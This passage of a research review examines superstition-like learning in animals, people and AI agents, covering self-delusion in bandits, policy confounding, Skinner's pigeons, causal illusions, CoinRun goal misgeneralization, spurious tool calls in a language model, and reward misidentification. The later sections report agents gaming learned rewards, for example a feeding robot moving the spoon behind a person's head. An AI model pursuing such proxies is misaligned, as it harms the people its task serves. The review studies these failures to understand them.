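Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The factor P(a | θ) belongs in the update only if whoever chose the action knew something about θ.

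Ortega and colleagues then use a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries arm 3 and gets nothing. This should lower its probability that arm 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%, so a failure makes the model more confident in the arm that failed.

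More data makes this worse. If arm 3 is one of the inferior arms, four tries of it produce one success and three failures on average. Correct updating would then divide the odds of arm 3 against the best arm by 9, but the model multiplies them by 144 because it treats its own choices as evidence.

In three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that made this error settled on the best arm once and on inferior arms twice. In one of these runs, it chose the same bad arm 19 times and won only 5 times. The corrected model ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three of its runs. These runs only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation above shows why it is likely.

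Standard bandit algorithms do not make this mistake, because they learn from the rewards of their choices and not from having made them. Language models are more vulnerable because their own text and text by others arrive in the same form. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small if the rest of the input reveals most of what the expert knew, and large if that input is ambiguous. They also warn that training a model on its own earlier text will confirm its errors.

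They propose to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each step. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough, however many there are. Once the model chooses differently from the expert in a recording, that recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from an expert who knew something different.

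### Habits that an agent creates for itself

In these examples, the misleading correlation came from a hidden state or from someone else's behavior. Under policy confounding, an agent creates the correlation through its own policy, so it can arise without the misleading cues that researchers in other experiments deliberately plant in the training environment.

Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a task called the Frozen T-Maze. An agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same color at the far end. It gets a reward of 1 at the matching goal and −1 at the other, and loses 0.1 per step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it.

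A trained agent might take the upper path whenever the signal is green and the lower path whenever it is purple. It can then forget the signal, because its location reveals which one it saw. The table shows how this correlation develops in a simplified maze. The upper path leads to the green goal, the lower path leads to the purple one, and both signals are equally common. The rewards leave out the penalty for each step.

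| How often the agent takes the matching path | Probability that the signal was green, given that the agent is on the upper path | Average reward at the end of the upper path |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.8 |
| 100% (optimal) | 100% | 1 |

The agent's location carries no information about the signal when the agent acts randomly, but identifies the signal exactly under the optimal policy. But if someone places the agent on the upper path regardless of the signal, the average reward for walking on is 0 in every row.

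### Why a policy can make information look unnecessary

Suau and colleagues describe the problem in terms of what an agent needs to remember. A Markov representation is a selection of information that is enough to predict rewards and what happens next, whatever the agent does. In the maze, the smallest such selection is the initial signal and the current location. A π-Markov representation only has to be enough in the situations the agent encounters under its policy π. For the optimal policy in the example, the location alone is enough after the first step, and an agent that never moves needs no information.

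Their Proposition 1 states that for any policy and any minimal Markov representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no additional information and sometimes needs less. The first part holds because predictions that are correct in every situation are also correct in the situations that the policy reaches. The second part holds because, as in the maze, a policy that never takes certain actions may never reach certain situations, so the agent doesn't need the information that would distinguish them.

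A further theorem shows that if a policy lets the agent drop information it would otherwise need, then observing the remaining information and setting it by intervention must give different predictions of rewards or later situations. Otherwise the smaller selection of information would work everywhere, and the original one would not have been minimal.

A policy can also make irrelevant information useful. If an agent always walks the same route from the same starting point, it can choose every step by looking at a clock. The clock has no effect on the reward, and the habit fails as soon as something delays the agent.

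These results show only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether agents take it, Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, and regularly tested them in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that pushed them from the upper path to the lower one and vice versa. These positions were also possible in the original maze, so the test required no new skill.

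At first, the agents' average reward rose both with and without ice. Once they had committed to their preferred paths, their average reward stayed high in the original maze but fell on the ice. An agent that relied entirely on its location would walk to the wrong goal after every such slip and receive −1 instead of 1. The results were averages over ten random seeds.

The researchers also checked whether the agents had stopped using the signal. At different stages of training, they swapped the signal in an agent's memory and measured how much its choices changed. After 10,000 steps, the swap had a strong effect near the goals. This effect later faded and disappeared, while the effect at the starting point grew. The agent had learned that the signal mattered at the end of the maze, then forgot this as its own behavior made the signal unnecessary there.

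### How the advantage function weakens habits

Policy-gradient methods often subtract a baseline from each reward, and Chung and colleagues showed that a low baseline can make an agent commit too early. *Breaking Habits* argues that a suitable baseline also weakens policy confounding. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average over the agent's usual actions. If the agent ignores some information, V also averages over all the situations that it no longer tells apart. Writing φ for the information that the agent still uses, *Breaking Habits* proves that

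A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | φ)) · (Q(s, a) − Q_other)

Q_other is the average value of the other situation-action combinations that share the same φ. The first factor approaches zero as a combination becomes routine, so the agent stops reinforcing what it almost always does.

The paper illustrates this with a corridor in which an agent must pick up a key and then open a door at the far end. Suppose the agent pays attention only to its location. The table shows what happens when the agent is next to the door and moves toward it.

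| | Random policy | Policy that takes the best action 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of having the key next to the door | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| Value of moving to the door with the key | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage with the key | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Value of moving to the door without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage without the key | −0.695 | −0.994 |

An agent trained on raw values gets a full update every time it opens the door with the key, and no update when it tries the door without the key. An agent trained on advantages hardly changes after a routine success but changes a lot after a rare failure. On average, both kinds of training push the policy in the same direction, but the difference matters because agents learn from small batches of experience, which may contain no failures.

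In experiments with ten random seeds, agents trained on advantages did well in the corridor, the Frozen T-Maze and a third small maze, even when a change forced them off their usual paths. Agents trained on raw values did poorly after such changes. These results held for both PPO and the older REINFORCE method. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied paths, so their location remained less predictive of the signal.

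This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which PPO agents used advantages and still failed on the ice. *Breaking Habits* suggests that a common programming choice is responsible. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the small updates for routine behavior large again. Adding this rescaling to the new experiments removed the benefit, which supports the explanation. The paper draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and does not guarantee that the method will lead agents to the true causes.

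### How much exploration is enough

Wider experience also weakens these habits. Suau and colleagues trained DQN agents, which learn from a store of past experiences that may come from many earlier policies. When the store held the latest 100,000 experiences, the agents still did well on the ice long after they had found the best policy. When it held only 10,000, their performance on the ice declined, because nearly all the stored experiences came from similar recent policies. Making 10% of their actions random prevented this decline even with the small store.

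PPO agents learn only from data collected by their current policy, but replacing 20% of their actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the T-Maze. The same change was not enough in the corridor with the key. In *Breaking Habits*, even an agent that moves completely at random has the key 83% of the time when it is next to the door. The change may have failed because random actions rarely take the agent there without the key, so it sees few cases that contradict the habit. Starting some training runs next to the door without the key would supply those cases.

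## Experiments with animals and people who cannot control the reward

Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear whether an action affected a reward. Psychologists can remove this doubt by delivering rewards on a schedule that does not depend on what the learner does. No action then affects the reward, so a learner that acts as if it controlled the reward is mistaken. It is harder to tell whether a learner repeats an action because of this mistake or for some other reason.

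### Skinner's pigeons

In the classic experiment, reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a food hopper into place for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. The birds usually repeated these movements five or six times between feedings.

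Skinner explained the rituals as a feedback loop. A bird happens to be turning when food arrives, and the food makes it more likely to turn again. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird will probably be turning again, and the food will strengthen the habit further. Many turns are not followed by food, and some food arrives during other movements, but the habit grows overall.

Skinner gave two reasons why this works best with short intervals. Just after eating, pigeons behave in much the same way and stay near the hopper, while ten seconds later they are doing many different things. An early second feeding is therefore more likely to reward the same movement as the first. A long wait also leaves time for more unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit. Fifteen-second intervals worked very well and one-minute intervals much less well, although one bird kept up an established ritual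 when Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes.

Another bird, fed once a minute, developed a hop from its right foot to its left. When Skinner withheld the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped, perhaps because it was used to hopping many times between feedings. The hop returned when the feedings resumed. After Skinner stopped and restarted the food a second time, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

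### Birds that behaved alike

If chance rewards shape the rituals, different birds should develop different ones, and the movements most often followed by food should grow stronger. Later experiments contradicted both predictions.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what four pigeons did in each second between free feedings. The food came either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as circling or flapping their wings. Later in the interval they settled into a single activity that usually lasted until the food came. All four eventually pecked at the wall that held the feeder.

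The early sessions are especially hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. At first, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than on anything else, so food followed this behavior most often. The behavior should have become stronger, but it abruptly disappeared and pecking replaced it. In one bird, this happened between the seventh and eighth sessions, although the bird had not pecked in any earlier session.

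In 1985, Timberlake and Lucas tested the chance explanation more directly in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*. Each row of the table describes a separate experiment with four pigeons and a 15-second feeding schedule.

| Test | Prediction if chance rewards shape behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the birds whatever they do | Different rituals in different birds | Nearly identical behavior: some circling, then bobbing, stepping and bumping along the feeder wall |
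| First train two birds to peck and two to turn | Trained movement continues, because food often follows it | Trained movement soon faded and the wall behavior took over |
| Stop the food for 12 sessions, then restart it | Possibly a new ritual | Same wall behavior returned |
| Give food for staying near the feeder | More wall behavior | No consistent increase |
| Withhold food for staying near the feeder | Little or no wall behavior | Wall behavior appeared in all four birds, then declined in three |

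Timberlake and Lucas conclude that regular feeding triggers ready-made patterns of food-seeking behavior. When they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds mostly walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground for food. Timberlake and Lucas rarely saw the pecking that Staddon and Simmelhag reported, and produced some only by using another strain of pigeon or running many more sessions. But both teams found that the birds behaved much more alike than Skinner's explanation implies.

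Skinner was right that pigeons develop repetitive behavior when food arrives regardless of what they do. The decline in the last experiment shows that rewards also have some influence on this behavior. Timberlake and Lucas acknowledge that they cannot rule out that chance rewards help sustain it. But if chance rewards sustained it, the birds should have become less alike over time, and if anything they became more alike. Skinner may have seen more variety because he did not sort the movements into systematic categories and probably watched the birds early in training.

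Pigeons may also be better judges of cause and effect than Skinner's account suggests. Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, describes a 1977 study in which Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could distinguish the results of their own actions from random events, and found that they did as well as people.

### Skinner's loop in an algorithm

Skinner's loop can work in an algorithm even if it does not explain the pigeons' behavior, because a simple algorithm has no feeding instincts to override it. For example, suppose an agent using the plain policy-gradient method has eight possible movements, equal starting preferences and a learning rate of 1, and always receives a reward of 1, whatever it does. The probability of its first movement, chosen at random, rises from 12.5% to 28%. If the agent repeats that movement, the probability rises to 47%, and after a third time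 to 62%.

Different agents develop different rituals, depending on which movements they happen to draw first. Averaged over many agents, no movement has an advantage. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward would prevent the rituals, because every update would then be zero.

This suggests a way to distinguish the two explanations in any system researchers can run repeatedly. If identical learners in identical conditions develop different habits, chance events early in learning are a likely cause. If they all develop the same habit, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as their design or environment.

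### Key sequences that made no difference

People also change their behavior in response to rewards they cannot influence. Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, had 281 people search an online game for key sequences that produced rewards. In each of 100 rounds, players entered any combination of four keys. The outcome was random, with a win rate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the group.

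Players tended to follow a win-stay, lose-shift strategy, repeating a sequence more often after a win than after a loss. The difference was over 15 percentage points at every win rate except 90%, where it was 4 points and not statistically significant. This strategy can make sense if conditions persist for a while and then change, as learners in the dynamic belief model expect, but here it had no effect on winning.

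Someone who followed this strategy strictly would use each sequence until it first failed, for an average of 1/(1 − p) rounds at a win rate of p, or about 1.1 rounds at a win rate of 10% and 10 rounds at 90%. Frequent rewards can therefore make a player settle on a few sequences even when no sequence works better than another. The players did use a narrower range of sequences at higher win rates, and *The formation of superstitions in an uncontrollable environment* reports the same pattern.

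Players also felt more in control when they won more often, although this effect leveled off above a win rate of 50%. Their sense of control depended more on how often they thought they had won than on how often they actually had. They tended to overestimate low win rates and underestimate high ones.

Half of the players also predicted their chance of winning before each outcome and rated their control every ten rounds. Higher predictions were followed by higher ratings of control. Higher ratings were followed by higher predictions over the next ten rounds, even after allowing for the earlier predictions. Lu and colleagues suggest that expecting to win and feeling in control reinforce each other, much as the action and the reward do in Skinner's loop.

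The evidence that winning increases the sense of control is strong, because the researchers assigned win rates at random. The evidence for the loop is weaker, because it relies on correlations over time. Players who made predictions during the game estimated their win rates more accurately and felt less in control than those who answered questions only at the end. Keeping track may have helped them, but the two groups were in separate studies.

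### Useless medicines and disconnected switches

To judge whether an action works, a person has to compare what happens with and without it. Psychologists call the difference contingency:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015) asked 64 psychology students to play doctors treating a fictitious disease. Each student saw 40 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one a medicine, and learned whether the patient recovered. Patients had a 75% chance of recovery with or without the medicine, so it had no effect (ΔP = 0). The students rated the medicine's effectiveness at 54 on average, on a scale from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (perfectly effective).

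They also tested a medicine that worked, with recovery rates of 75% among treated patients and 12.5% among untreated ones. The students rated it 70 on average, so they could tell the two medicines apart, but they greatly overrated the useless one.

Their own choices may have contributed to this. They gave the useless medicine to 72% of patients on average, or about 29 out of 40. At a 75% recovery rate, about 22 patients would recover after treatment and 8 without it. If half of the patients were treated, 15 would recover in each group. Blanco and colleagues argue that people give too much weight to cases in which the action and the outcome occur together, so frequent use makes a useless medicine look better.

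Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2022), in *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs*, found a similar illusion with a switch and a light bulb. The bulb came on in 75% of trials whether or not people pressed the switch. The 100 participants in the main analysis rated the switch's control over the bulb at 50 out of 100 on average, and those who pressed it more often tended to give higher ratings. The researchers excluded another 11 people who had always or never pressed it. These people could not compare pressing with not pressing, much like a bandit learner that has settled on one arm.

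Lu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated their influence more when good outcomes were more common. This is consistent with overweighting coincidences, because actions happen to precede a success more often when successes are common.

The studies by Blanco and Torres do not prove that frequent action causes the illusion. People who come to believe that a switch works may press it more often, or people may use a medicine frequently because they are trying to cure patients rather than test it. Both average ratings are also close to the middle of the scale, and some participants may have chosen the middle because they were unsure.

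Differences between people suggest that the data they collect and the way they interpret it both affect their beliefs. In the experiment with the medicines, believers in the paranormal gave the useless medicine higher ratings, and their more frequent use of it fully accounted for the difference. In the experiment with the switch, people who endorsed pseudoscientific beliefs gave higher ratings even after allowing for how often they had pressed it.

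### Monkeys that ranked unranked pictures

Random rewards may also lead animals to more elaborate beliefs than "this action works". In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022) showed three rhesus monkeys pairs of pictures and rewarded some choices with water. One set of five pictures had a hidden ranking, and choosing the higher-ranked picture always earned the reward. A second set had no ranking. Trials with the two sets were mixed at random, and the monkeys saw new pictures in every session.

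The researchers used two reward schedules for the unranked set. Under the neutral schedule, the monkeys received rewards about as often as in the ranked set, whichever picture they chose. The other schedule discouraged preferences. Its probability of reward was

1 − 0.7ⁿ⁺¹

where n is the number of trials in which the monkey had passed over the picture since last choosing it. A picture that the monkey had just chosen would pay 30% of the time if chosen again, rising to 51% after one trial without being chosen and 66% after two. A monkey that kept choosing its favorites would therefore receive less water.

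The researchers used the monkeys' choices to estimate how much they preferred each picture. To measure how strongly the monkeys ranked the pictures, they then calculated how steeply preference fell from the most to the least preferred. Random choices also produce a slope when the pictures are sorted this way, so the table includes that slope for comparison. The table also shows choices simulated by Q-learning with the settings that best fitted the monkeys' behavior.

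| | Slope under neutral schedule | Slope under discouraging schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Monkeys | 0.74 | 0.40 |

Under the neutral schedule, Q-learning formed a ranking as strong as the monkeys' from chance rewards alone. The monkeys applied theirs more consistently to pairs of pictures they had not seen together during training. Under the discouraging schedule, Q-learning formed no ranking, because choosing a picture made it less rewarding. The monkeys still ranked the pictures, and two of the three applied the ranking to new pairs.

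On unranked pairs, the monkeys were about as likely to repeat a choice whether or not it had been rewarded, unlike the people in the key-sequence experiment. Jin and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had learned from the ranked pictures to expect a ranking everywhere. All three had previously trained on ordered pictures for between a month and several years.

However, the monkeys may have consistently chosen some pictures because they liked them, not because they believed those pictures brought more reward. Jin and colleagues leave the role of such preferences to future research. The simulations make it unlikely that chance rewards alone explain the monkeys' choices, but they tested only one simple form of Q-learning and do not identify another cause.

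### When false beliefs are worth their cost

A learner can act on a cause that does not exist or miss one that does. Demanding more evidence before acting reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Natural selection may therefore not remove false beliefs, even if they waste effort. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) summarizes a common argument that accepting some false beliefs is worthwhile if they do little harm compared with the possible benefits of a true one. It cites Beck and Forstmeier (2007) on the value of looking for patterns.

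Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, express this as an inequality. Natural selection favors responding to a possible cause if

pb > c

where p is the probability that the link is real, b is the benefit of responding if it is, and c is the cost of responding. Mills illustrates the idea with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass, which could be a cat or the wind. If escaping a cat is worth 100 times as much as the effort of hiding, the mouse should hide whenever the probability of a cat is above 1%. It could be wrong 98 times out of 100 and still be better off than a mouse that ignored every rustle.

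The inequality justifies an action, but not necessarily a false belief. The mouse can hide while correctly estimating the probability of a cat at 2%, and would have a false belief only if it overestimated that probability. The inequality also treats p as given, although animals have to estimate it from experience. If the mouse always hides before it can see what made the noise, it may never learn how rare cats are. What an animal gains or loses by an action can also change. Mills quotes Kevin Abbott's suggestion that some superstitions may be "cognitive wisdom teeth", left over from traits that were useful in an earlier environment.

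Abbott and Thomas Sherratt (2011) add learning to the argument with a two-armed bandit. Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011) describes a version in which one arm returns 30 cents for every 25-cent bet and the player knows nothing about the other. In the model, a superstition means choosing the less profitable arm. The learner balances exploration against immediate reward as well as possible but can still end up with the wrong arm, like the seller who stops experimenting with prices.

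According to the abstract that Mills reprints, superstitions are more likely if their drawbacks are small compared with their perceived benefits and if the learner already believes in them. Suppose a player wins half of all games, with or without a lucky charm, but wins the first three games with it. The player starts the count with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so after these three wins the estimated win rate with the charm is 4/5, or 80%. If the player wins half of the later games with the charm, the estimate falls toward 50%.

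If the inconvenience of carrying the charm is as bad as a 10-point drop in the win rate, the player should give it up when the estimate falls to 60%, which takes about 10 more games. If it is only as bad as a 1-point drop, reaching the point to give up takes about 145 games. If carrying the charm is no inconvenience, the player has no reason to stop, because the estimate stays above 50%.

Mills reports that in the model, repeated trials tend to persuade believers that a charm does not work, but can also turn doubters into believers. This may be because a doubter with many trials has more reason to test the charm than one with only a few, and may get lucky.

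Compte argues that low costs do not explain why false beliefs survive years of contrary evidence. For example, some nurses in maternity wards believe that more babies arrive at full moon. In Compte's model, people keep a simple tally that moves up one step for evidence in favor of a theory and down one step for evidence against it, within fixed limits. After s steps, the odds they give the theory are

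ρ · dˢ

where ρ is their starting odds and d is how much each step counts. Because the tally has only a few positions, it usually pays to ignore weak evidence, which would mostly add noise. But this causes trouble when the evidence for a theory is rare and strong while the evidence against it is common and weak.

Suppose 5% of nights on a ward are unusually busy, and the theory is that full moons double this to 10%. A busy full-moon night doubles the odds in favor of the theory, while a quiet one lowers them by only about 5%. If the moon has no effect, 20 full moons will bring one busy night and 19 quiet ones on average. Together, these nights should lower the odds by about 28%. A nurse who ignores the quiet nights would instead double the odds, and become more convinced with every busy full moon.

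Compte suggests that people can reduce this error by considering evidence in large batches. The quiet nights then count together, and the nurse can see that full-moon nights are no busier than the rest.

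## Experiments that train agents alongside a misleading cue

Researchers can build a misleading correlation into an artificial agent's training environment by pairing a cue with success. At test time they separate the cue from the goal, for example by moving the goal elsewhere, and see which one the agent follows. Unlike correlations that come from the agent's own policy, these are in the training environment from the start.

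da Costa Cunha and colleagues ran a very simple version with CartPole, a game in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The agent needs only four numbers, which describe the position and motion of the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight more numbers that pointed to the best action during training but were pure noise at test time. They used three versions of the game with different poles. PPO agents that saw all twelve numbers averaged 416 to 490 points under training conditions and 14 to 23 points at test.

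A method called CausalPPO scored almost the same under both conditions, between 346 and 500 points, but its agents never received the eight planted numbers. The comparison therefore measures how much the planted numbers harmed performance, but does not show how an agent could discover which inputs to ignore.

### Deceptive games and an apparent superstition

Some earlier experiments separated cue and success less cleanly. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on four small games whose early rewards lead away from the best strategy. They used A2C, an actor-critic method, and trained five agents per game, each from a different random seed.

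In one game, flowers are worth nothing as seeds and up to ten points when fully grown. The agents' scores rose at first and then fell, because the agents came to collect the flowers too quickly for them to grow. They ended with an average of 229 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the results of their actions, scored 605.

The apparent superstition arose in a game called Invest, in which an agent can hand points to three bankers. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. The red banker offers the best return, but all five agents settled on the green one, perhaps because it pays back soonest. After investing, they ran to a far corner on the right, waited there for the payment, and ran back to invest again. Waiting next to the banker would have let them reinvest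 sooner.

Bontrager and colleagues compare this to Skinner's pigeons. The walk to the corner takes about as long as the payment takes to arrive, so an agent that heads there gets the payment at about the time it reaches the corner. Its location then predicts the payment without affecting it. Some agents always chose the top corner and others the bottom one, which looks like the result of chance early in training. But all of them went to the right, so the layout of the game and the length of the delay probably mattered too.

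The researchers inferred the agents' false belief from scores and replays. A more direct test would be to move an agent to the corner immediately after it invests and check whether the critic predicts the payment too early.

### Learning from the scoreboard

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a misleading cue that was already present in a video game. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 new levels. They then mapped which parts of the screen influenced the agents, and the maps highlighted the scoreboard, the timer and background objects such as clouds. These change as the character advances, so they correlate with progress.

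An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, average rewards on the new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was about 40. This was an intervention, so the improvement is good evidence that the scoreboard had been misleading the agents.

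Song and colleagues explain the problem with a simple linear controller. Suppose the agent sees some features that look the same in every level and others that change from level to level, and that either set is enough to work out the right action in the training level. Then every controller of the form

action = α · (action based on shared features) + (1 − α) · (action based on level-specific features)

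is perfect in that level, whatever the value of α. Only α = 1 also works in other levels, but the training reward gives the agent no reason to prefer it. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary training from random starting weights leaves some reliance on the level-specific features.

In their simulations, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features. Larger networks often did better, so greater size does not necessarily make a network more prone to relying on those features. In one test, the researchers showed three image-processing networks only the level-specific features, so they could succeed only by memorizing levels. The smallest could memorize 30 levels, the middle one 2, and the largest fewer than 2.

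### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

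The share of coins that an agent collects can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for coins collected by chance, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

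They also examined the critic separately, using 950 images from different parts of the levels. The critic gave much higher values to positions near the end, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This value estimate is a false belief, because it ties the reward to the end of the level when the reward came from the coin.

The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of it, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Its policy seems to have been to move right, even where its own value estimates were higher for staying at the wall. Correcting the critic might therefore not have corrected the agent's behavior.

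### Needless web searches

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models when to call tools such as a web search or a Python interpreter. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this training can make a model choose a tool based on an irrelevant label in the question.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions, which typically benefit from web search, and 500 mathematical questions, which typically benefit from Python. In each training run, they added one cue to every question of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a label that looked like an entry in a web index, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between tags, a format common in search-based systems. Three others suggested programming: a notebook header, the first line of a Python script, and a "code"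 tag. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a tool.

Training used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it used.

At test time, the researchers asked each question with and without the cue and compared how often the model called the tool:

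ΔSearch = search rate with cue − search rate without cue

The table shows the results on mathematical questions after training with a cue on the factual questions. The mathematical training questions come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems that the training did not include.

| Cue | DeepMath: searches with / without cue | GSM8K: searches with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
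| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. When the researchers trained the model without a cue, the difference was at most 1.8 points, so the cues did not have this effect by themselves.

A developer who checked only the final answers could miss the problem. The web-index label caused that increase of 39.2 points on GSM8K, but accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. The answer-tag instruction reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

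### Does competence make shortcuts possible?

When the programming cues accompanied the mathematical questions in training, they hardly increased needless Python calls on factual questions. To explain this, Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. Over the 30 training steps, the model's accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematical ones stayed between 45% and 50%.

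The cues might also have differed in strength, so the researchers swapped them. The table shows the largest increase in needless tool calls for each combination.

| Questions with the cue in training | Search cues | Programming cues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (needless searches at test) | 39.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Mathematical (needless Python calls at test) | 2.2 points | 5.2 points |

The 5.2 points are weak evidence of a learned shortcut, because the same cue produced a 4.1-point increase in a model trained without it.

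The first row supports the conclusion that a cue's meaning matters. The task, the tool and the perfect correlation were the same, but cues that suggested searching had a much larger effect. The model presumably associated them with searching before this training began.

The evidence for the role of competence is weaker. The experiment covers two kinds of questions and two tools, and the model improved on only one of them. Any other difference between searching and programming could explain the result. For example, running code to answer a factual question may be less natural for the model than searching the web for help with a mathematical one.

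"Competence" may also be the wrong word. The model already solved more than half of the DeepMath questions and about 90% of GSM8K before training, but it did not improve during training. A policy-gradient method strengthens the link between a cue and a tool when calls to the tool lead to above-average rewards. If Python calls added little to the model's accuracy, training would have done little to encourage them, with or without a cue. Measuring the cue's effect at several stages of learning one task would test this more directly. Repeating the runs would also help, because each result comes from a single random seed.

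Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by rewarding the choice of tool as well as the answer. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and the total reward was

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

The increase in needless searches then fell to 0.3 points or less for all three search cues, and accuracy on the mathematical questions did not fall overall. But these questions rarely need a search, so a model that had stopped searching would do equally well on this measure. The remedy also depends on the judge correctly identifying which calls are necessary.

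### Learned rewards that fail when an agent pursues them

In the CoinRun and tool experiments, success earned the intended reward. In many systems, the reward itself comes from a model that has learned to predict which of two results people prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that this reward model gives to results A and B, the predicted probability that people prefer B is

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

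Training adjusts the reward model's scores to match recorded preferences. The model can base its scores on the wrong feature, and an agent that learns from them will pursue that feature.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they generated 52,326 preferences from a known true reward, trained a reward model on them, and trained agents on the learned reward. The results are averages over three random seeds.

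| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new comparisons | Success of agents trained on learned reward | Success of agents trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, rather than a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward therefore encouraged the robot to move the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to spin its arm.

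The agents had learned to do well on the reward they were given. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored their behavior higher than that of agents trained on the true reward. Its high accuracy on new comparisons did not prevent this because those comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data. De Haan and colleagues' imitation learners had the same problem, but here the agent's search for reward also leads it toward behavior that the recorded attempts do not cover.

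Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, which greatly improved performance in the reaching task but did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was a relevant one used in the wrong way. When they hid the position of the food from the reward model, success in the feeding task fell from 97.3% to 4%. Agents with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time when they trained on the true reward, so the food's position was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

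### Reward models that credit length and style

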